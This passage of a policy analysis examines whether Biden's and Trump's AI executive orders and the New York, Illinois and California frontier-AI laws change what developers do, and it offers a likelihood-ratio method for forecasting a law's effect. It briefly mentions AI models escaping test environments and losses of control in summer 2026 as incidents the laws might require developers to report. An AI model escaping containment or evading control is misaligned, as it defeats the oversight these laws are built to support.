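Illinois's new law complicates the test because it requires independent audits of frontier models, and many of its duties begin in 2028. A company that hires an auditor in 2027 could be keeping its promise to Trump, preparing for the Illinois law, or both. The auditor's contract might help distinguish these motives. If it covers only what Illinois requires, the law is the more likely cause. If it includes work that the accord describes but Illinois doesn't require, that would be some evidence that the promise mattered.

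## Testing executive orders

An executive order can bind AI developers only through powers Congress has already given federal agencies. So a reader can test an order by separating the tasks it gives agencies from the requirements it places on developers, then finding the statute behind each requirement.

### The one demand on developers in order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, mostly assigned tasks to agencies. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to establish guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming it (Federal Register, 2023). The Energy Department had the same deadline to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Developers didn't have to follow the guidelines or use the tools.

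Section 4.2 did impose a requirement on developers. It directed the Commerce Department to start requiring reports within 90 days from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-teaming. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

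Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government, but not to take precautions. Until official red-teaming guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any tests it "has conducted" on dangers such as biological weapons, so a company that had run none had no results to report. The section also didn't require anyone to hold back a model that did badly.

The order based this demand mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report on large future models.

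Critics doubted that the Act suited the order's purpose. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that the Act exists to ensure national defence, while the order also responded to broader worries such as discrimination and lost jobs. This objection is weaker against section 4.2 than against the whole order, because the reports it required concerned weapons, hacking and the theft of models. No court settled the question before the order ended.

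In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report to the Commerce Department. The reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many companies filed them, how complete they were or whether officials acted on any. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

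Section 4.2 probably changed one thing developers did, since some sent information to the government under a legal demand. There is no public evidence that it changed how they trained, tested or guarded their models.

### What a completed task shows

In July 2024 the White House reported that agencies had finished every task due by then on schedule. Even if the agencies did the tasks well, this is poor evidence about developers, because an agency can complete most such tasks without any company changing what it does. For example, the Commerce Department completed a task on red-teaming by publishing guidelines, regardless of whether any developer changed its tests.

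Some tasks required even less than a finished rule. The order directed the department to "propose" regulations requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The department could complete that task by publishing a proposal, which is not legally binding.

Suppose an order contains 100 tasks, of which 98 concern only agencies and two require something from developers. If the agencies do all their work and the developers ignore both requirements, the completion rate is 98%. It would be more useful to count only the two requirements and look for evidence at the companies.

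Agency work can still influence developers indirectly, in ways that a count of completed tasks doesn't measure. Order 14110's computing threshold is the best example. American frontier AI bills often use a high threshold inspired by the order, as CSIS notes, and SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26. That number helps determine which companies California regulates, even though the order is no longer in force.

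### The first testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department. The institute would get access to the companies' major new models before and after release to test them for dangerous capabilities.

The order had told the department to start work on evaluating AI capabilities, which helped give companies a government body to sign these agreements with. But signing was voluntary, and the institute had no power to block a release if a test went badly. The agreements were therefore closer to the White House commitments of 2023 than to the reporting demand, though they did name who would do the testing.

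### What happened after the revocation

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was one of many listed in Executive Order 14148, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation gives researchers a rare chance to see what happens when a measure disappears. If developers did something only because of the order, they should have stopped once it was revoked.

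| Practice linked to the order | After January 2025 | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the Commerce Department on large training runs | Apparently stopped | Few; the reports mainly served the government |
| Government testing before release | Continued, and spread to more companies | Free expertise, reputation, good relations with officials |
| Companies' own red-teaming | Continued | Habit, customers, earlier promises, European and Californian law |
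| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Moved into state law | Legislators needed a number, and this one was familiar |

The reports are the clearest case because they were the only practice in the table that the order compelled, and no public evidence suggests that they continued without it. Companies may still privately tell officials about their training plans, but nothing published shows that they do so regularly.

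Government testing, by contrast, expanded after President Trump revoked the order. His administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title, but kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 the center signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. This raised the number of companies from two to five, so the testing didn't depend on the order by then.

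Companies have their own reasons to accept this testing. Government specialists may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a company's staff don't, and a company can mention the tests when it sells to cautious customers. Concern after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 may also explain why more companies signed.

But a practice that survives revocation could still have begun because of the order. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, hired a team in 2024 to prepare the reports that section 4.2 required. The team also found flaws in Tarn's security, so Tarn kept it when the reporting requirement ended. The order would still have caused the hiring. An investigator would have to learn why Tarn hired the team, since its continued existence doesn't show whether the order was the reason.

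The revocation is also an imperfect test because companies had months of warning that the order might not last. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal it, and a company that expected the demand to disappear had less reason to make lasting changes to meet it. Other laws also took effect soon after the revocation, including the EU's duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable.

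### The order against state AI laws

Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, aimed instead to discourage states from regulating AI. It would affect developers only if it weakened the state laws they had to obey.

The order's main tool was an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. Its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, for instance as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* concludes that creating the task force could not by itself displace any state law. It lists the steps that would follow: the Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force, the task force would sue, and a judge would have to grant an injunction.

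| What the order called for | What happened |
|---|---|
| A litigation task force | The Attorney General issued a memo about it on 9 January 2026 |
| A published list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March | Not public by late April |
| Federal Trade Commission guidance on when federal law overrides state AI laws, by 11 March | Not public by late April |
| A notice tying broadband money to state AI laws, by 11 March | Not released by late September |
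| A proposal for a federal law overriding state ones | Published in March; four pages long |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported three missed March deadlines, but added that these were hard assignments for agencies, which needed policies that could survive in court. The proposal for Congress was more a list of priorities than a detailed plan.

#### Lawsuits

In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The law covered AI used in decisions such as hiring, and it bound both the companies that build such systems and those that use them. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. This appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking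 to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

The order plausibly led the Justice Department to join xAI's lawsuit, but the link is uncertain. Colorado's was the only state AI law that the order singled out, but the Commerce Department had not published the list that was supposed to start the process. Axios could not get the Justice Department to confirm that the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). xAI had already sued, so there would have been a lawsuit without the government.

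*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the law by July, when a new federal proposal still targeted it. The order may not have caused the repeal. Proskauer noted that people in Colorado were already trying to amend and delay the law when xAI sued, and that the suit reflected a fear that those efforts would fail. An investigator would need to know what changed legislators' minds, and whether they mentioned the federal government or local employers.

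In August the Justice Department also filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in pictures (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case concerned the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois.

#### Broadband money

The funding threat was potentially more powerful because states could lose money without a court ruling against their laws. It applied to up to $21 billion, the money left in a $42 billion broadband programme after states had paid for building networks. In June 2026 Arielle Roth, who heads the agency in charge, told Congress that "no final decision" had been made on the notice about AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

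The notice still hadn't appeared by late September. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that by then the agency had also repeatedly missed its own deadlines for explaining how any state could use the remaining money. Because states without AI laws were waiting too, the delay itself wasn't a penalty for regulating AI.

In June, California and Illinois were the only states still without approval for their main broadband plans. Nanette Barragán, a member of Congress from California, suspected political motives and called them among the "bluest" states. Roth denied that she had been told to slow California's application. Even if Barragán was right, hostility to Democratic states would explain the delay just as well as hostility to AI laws. Illinois's governor still signed SB 315 in July, before the state had a signed broadband agreement.

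In November California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD funding while disputing the federal conditions attached to it. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) describes a dispute about net neutrality and telephone rules, so it doesn't show the AI order having an effect.

#### State bills and companies' compliance

The White House may have had more influence by calling state legislators than by issuing executive orders. In April, Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. It can make such calls without an executive order, although the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding could make them more persuasive. Comparing a bill's text before and after a call would show whether legislators gave way, and interviews might reveal which threat they took seriously.

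Elsewhere the order doesn't seem to have stopped states from acting. Illinois has a new law, and in November 2026, nearly a year after the order, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect less than two months after the unit's creation.

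Lawyers advised companies to keep complying with state laws. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block told organisations to watch the federal process while preparing for the state laws due to take effect, and Proskauer gave employers similar advice about Colorado. Large developers acted in line with this advice. Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI published its own in May 2026.

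No developer is publicly known to have reduced its compliance because of the order. A company could have postponed hiring compliance staff without telling anyone, but abandoning compliance with SB 53 would have been risky because the law was about to take effect and the federal government had not obtained a ruling against it.

### When an order changes what developers do

An executive order's effect on developers seems to depend most on whether Congress has granted the president a power that fits his aim. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to act on the models' deployment, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, but companies could choose whether to give the government early access. On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive blocking people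 who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. Export controls rest on statutes, so Anthropic could not simply decline to take part.

A legal power also needs an agency that can use it and finish the job. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department a specific task, a deadline and a list of what to collect. The December 2025 order also named agencies and set deadlines, but several agencies missed them, and in court the agencies needed judges to agree that the state laws were invalid.

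An order of September 2026 gives federal agencies a clear instruction but requires nothing of developers, which makes it almost purely symbolic. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while the existing legal definition stays the same. Agencies could comply fully without any company training or testing a model differently.

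Because the next president can revoke an executive order, its effect on developers lasts only if they have another reason to comply. Government testing survived because companies and two administrations found it useful, while the training reports apparently ended when the government stopped requiring them. An order can therefore be a good way to start a practice that companies will come to value, but it is a poor way to get information they would rather withhold, unless Congress later makes the requirement a statute.

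## Judging a law in its first months

The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Collecting evidence of what they changed will take a year or more, but legislators in other states may decide whether to copy them long before then. Any judgment in the first months therefore has to be a forecast of how likely the law is to change what developers do, based on evidence that starts to appear before the law passes.

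### Before passage

The earliest sign is which duties legislators cut. A cut is most worrying if the duty would have helped outsiders check compliance with the others. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to write their safety protocols in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. That would have discouraged phrases such as "may consider". The amended Act has no such clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". But the rewrite also made it easier for companies to write vague protocols.

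Counting the duties cut from a bill can mislead, because legislators may strengthen other parts of it in the same negotiation. New York's RAISE Act lost several duties when it was amended, but the amendments also moved oversight from the attorney general to a new specialised office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

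Industry opposition to a bill is another sign, because it suggests that companies expect the law to burden them, though perhaps only with paperwork. The Kiowa County Press reported that industry groups opposed the bills in both California and New York. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's bill "overly prescriptive" but also complained that it was "untethered to measurable standards". Companies may oppose a weak law for fear that stricter ones will follow, or welcome a strong law because it burdens their rivals more. Their requests about individual clauses are more informative. A company that supports a bill but asks legislators to remove the audits probably expects the audits to matter.

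### From passage to the start date

When a law passes, anyone can check whether the enforcer has its own money, staff and deadlines. A funded office makes it more likely that someone will read what companies file, but doesn't ensure they will read it well. New York City's officials missed most of the potential breaches of its hiring law that the state's auditors later found.

Delays usually suggest that enforcement is a low priority, but the reason matters. Illinois's legislators wrote a delay for audits into their law from the start. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this gives people roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law will require. Postponing the audits again in late 2027, after auditors had prepared, would be a much worse sign.

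Official guidance shows that a regulator is thinking about how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* argues that early choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be, will shape California's risk management for years. But guidance can weaken a law, for instance if the regulator tells companies that a one-page framework is enough.

A company's hiring and contracts are better signs of change than its announcements. If Tarn, the invented developer, advertises for a compliance lawyer, its documents will probably improve. If it hires engineers to run more safety tests, its practice may change too. A contract that gives an outside team a month with every new model before release would be stronger evidence, because it costs money and could delay a release. Other new contracts may only settle who pays if something goes wrong. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, so they may have to ask the testers.

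### During the first year

If a regulator refuses a filing or makes a company correct it, officials have read the filing and have some standard in mind. Corrections are a misleading sign if they cover only trivial errors, such as a missing address. A regulator may also ask for corrections privately, so a lack of public ones doesn't show that filings go unchecked. Questions from a regulator are weaker evidence, unless they are as specific as those the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents.

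The best sign in the first year that a law is changing what developers do is a release that a company delayed, restricted or redesigned because of the law. The company's stated reason may not be the real one, so records from before the decision are more reliable than explanations after it.

### Recording a forecast

A useful forecast of a law's effect specifies a practice, its baseline, a date and the result that would prove the forecast wrong. Without these details, someone who predicts that a law "will make a difference" can claim success whatever happens.

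| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | An outside team tests a major model before its release |
| Baseline | 40% of covered developers' major models in the year before legislators introduced the bill |
| Date | The end of the law's first year |
| Prediction | At least 70% of models released that year |
| Proved wrong by | Any share below 70% |
| Cancelled if | Congress overrides the law before that date |

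Even if the share reaches 75%, the law may not have caused the increase. To forecast the law's effect, one could predict that the share will rise at least 20 percentage points more at developers the law covers than at similar developers it doesn't cover. This second forecast is harder to check, so it makes sense to record both.

The forecaster should also write down a probability and update it as signs appear. A sign's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the sign if the forecast will come true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the forecast will fail. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. With several signs, Bayes' rule is easier to apply to odds:

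odds = probability / (1 − probability)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the forecaster starts at 30%, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. She then sees three signs. All the numbers are invented.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Legislators fund the enforcer | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| They postpone one duty by six months | 0.5 | 0.43 | 30% |
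| The regulator rejects a vague framework | 3 | 1.29 | 56% |

The ratios are guesses, so 56% means little more than "somewhat more likely than not". But a reader who disagrees with a ratio can change it and recalculate the estimate. If a rejected framework deserves a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, for example, the estimate falls to 39%.

#### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, both if the forecast comes true and if it fails. Suppose the legislature gives a regulator $10 million, and the regulator hires staff, opens a website for filings and holds a conference. If the forecaster gives each of these a ratio of 2 and multiplies them, her estimate rises from 30% to 77%. But all three followed from the same $10 million, and an agency with that money would probably have done them whether or not the law was going to work. If she counts them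 as one sign with a ratio of 2, her estimate rises only to 46%.

New York is a real but less clear case. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced her AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Both offices were preparing for the same start date, so the two signs are not fully independent. But the Act required registration and not the unit, so the attorney general's decision to create one is additional evidence. A forecaster might give the portal a ratio of 1.2, and then give the unit a ratio of 1.5 given that the portal had already opened.

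### What New York and Illinois add to California's law

The details in this comparison come from the official texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | California's thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state; exempts academic research at the state's universities | California's thresholds |
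| Enforcer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general sues for the main penalties | The state's emergency management agency; the attorney general sues for the main penalties |
| Funding | Large developers share the cost of running the law | The same |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | Registration and incident reports from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
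| Main penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million each | The same |
| First annual state report | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Both laws require large frontier developers to register and pay their share of the costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A company that doesn't register can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its unpaid share. Each state must also publish a list of the companies that register.

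That list may be the most useful addition for anyone counting how many companies comply, because California doesn't require companies to tell the state that its law covers them. A company could still wrongly decide that it is below the thresholds, but outsiders will see that it isn't on the list and can question its decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published frameworks for California's law, which uses the same thresholds, so it would be strange if either were missing.

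The fees may help too. Neither law gives a formula for dividing the costs, but if New York split a hypothetical $12 million budget equally, three registered companies would pay $4 million each and six would pay $2 million each. Registered companies would therefore have a financial reason to tell the state about rivals that haven't registered.

#### New York's office and its rules

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. Illinois also chose 72 hours, although CSIS lists its deadline as 15 days. But New York and Illinois both copied California's definition of such an incident, which probably doesn't cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody is hurt. Developers would then not have to report the intrusion in either state, so the shorter deadline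 wouldn't help.

New York could remedy this through its office, which may write rules that require more reporting than the Act does. The office could try to require reports of escapes from test environments even when nobody is injured, though a company might argue in court that this goes beyond the statute. Whether the office proposes such a rule in 2027 will be a better sign of its ambitions than its press releases.

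Lawyers and legislators also disagree about whether New York requires more of safety frameworks than California does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that the two laws require as identical. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists a duty to describe safety plans "in detail" among the protections that go beyond California's. The text of New York's law supports the Senate, since it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. But the lawyers may still be right in practice if companies give New York the same documents they wrote for California and the office accepts them.

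A larger weakness of New York's law is that it doesn't require audits, protect whistleblowers or give the office a specific power to inspect models.

#### Illinois's audits

Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, and must report any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

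If Tarn skipped the hospital test it had promised, an auditor should notice that the results were missing, whereas California would probably have to rely on an employee to report it. But the auditor checks only whether Tarn followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. The law also guarantees officials only the redacted report, and Tarn decides, within limits, what to redact.

Illinois protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. It also extends its general whistleblower law to any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

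Companies probably can't avoid these rules by leaving the states that have them. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

#### What should be visible if the laws work

| | After six months (July 2027) | After twelve months (January 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| New York | A list of registered developers; frameworks more detailed than the California versions; experienced staff; draft rules | Final rules; at least one filing that the office sent back; a safety test or release that a developer changed, with records linking the change to the law |
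| Illinois | A list that matches New York's; a working channel for incident reports | Published frameworks; named auditors with signed contracts and enough time to examine the company |

If New York's law has produced only a list and some frameworks reused from California after a year, a forecaster should considerably lower her estimate of the law's effect. The same record in Illinois would be much weaker evidence, because that law's most important duty will have only just begun. The first audits could arrive at any time in 2028, and the first useful comparison, between one year's audit and the next, probably won't be possible until 2029.

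A lack of published incidents would tell us little in either state, because the incident reports are exempt from public records laws.

### A bill that would make conduct easier to check

California may go further than Illinois. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large developers, which the bill defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. They would also have to report incidents, including losses of control like those of summer 2026, within 24 hours.

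Unlike Illinois's auditors, the evaluators would be assigned by the state, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. They would also be inside the company while it worked, so if Tarn skipped its hospital test, an evaluator might notice before the release, whereas an annual auditor might find out months later. But evaluators can check only what they can see, and those who spend years with the same employees may become too sympathetic to them, as bank examiners sometimes do.

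AB 1 is still a proposal, and California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). In *RTFB*, a reading of the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. He adds that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and that Attorney General Bonta, who would have to enforce the law, is a co-sponsor. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bill. These are good signs for its passage, but employees don't speak for their companies, and many of the endorsements are reactions to the same incidents, so they shouldn't count as independent signs.

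The clause on embedded evaluators is the one to watch, because legislators could remove it before passing AB 1, as they removed the outside audits from SB 53.

### Laws that harden and laws that fade

One objection is that early verdicts are based too much on visible paperwork. A regulator can open a portal in a month, while a change in how engineers treat safety may take years. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this quickly. If that is right, someone who dismissed these laws in 2027 might be overlooking the first stage of stronger regulation.

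American employment discrimination law supports the objection. To get the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through the Senate, its supporters agreed to weaken the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which could investigate complaints and try to settle them but couldn't sue employers. Workers could sue employers themselves, and they sent the commission almost 9,000 complaints in its first year, several times as many as it had expected. In 1972 Congress gave the commission the power to sue and extended the law to smaller employers. The complaints were an early sign that workers would use the law and press for a stronger one, and a forecaster who looked only at the commission's powers would have missed it.

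The Noise Control Act of 1972 required the Environmental Protection Agency to limit the noise of new products such as trucks. The agency had an office for this work and issued standards for trucks and air compressors within a few years, so the early signs were good. Then the Reagan administration decided that noise was a matter for states and cities, and the office lost its funding in 1982. Congress never repealed the Act, but it has almost no funding.

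These cases are a reason to forecast early, date the forecast and revisit it. In 1966 a forecaster could reasonably have given the discrimination law a low probability of changing behavior, then raised it as complaints and lawsuits accumulated. In 1976 she could have been optimistic about the noise law, then changed her mind when the noise office lost its budget. The cases also suggest following signs such as funding and new powers after the first year. Fees from developers fund New York's office, so it is less exposed to a budget cut than the noise office was, although legislators could still change the fees. The office's annual reports must include any amendments it recommends. If it asks for inspection powers in 2028 and legislators grant them, the RAISE Act will become more enforceable.
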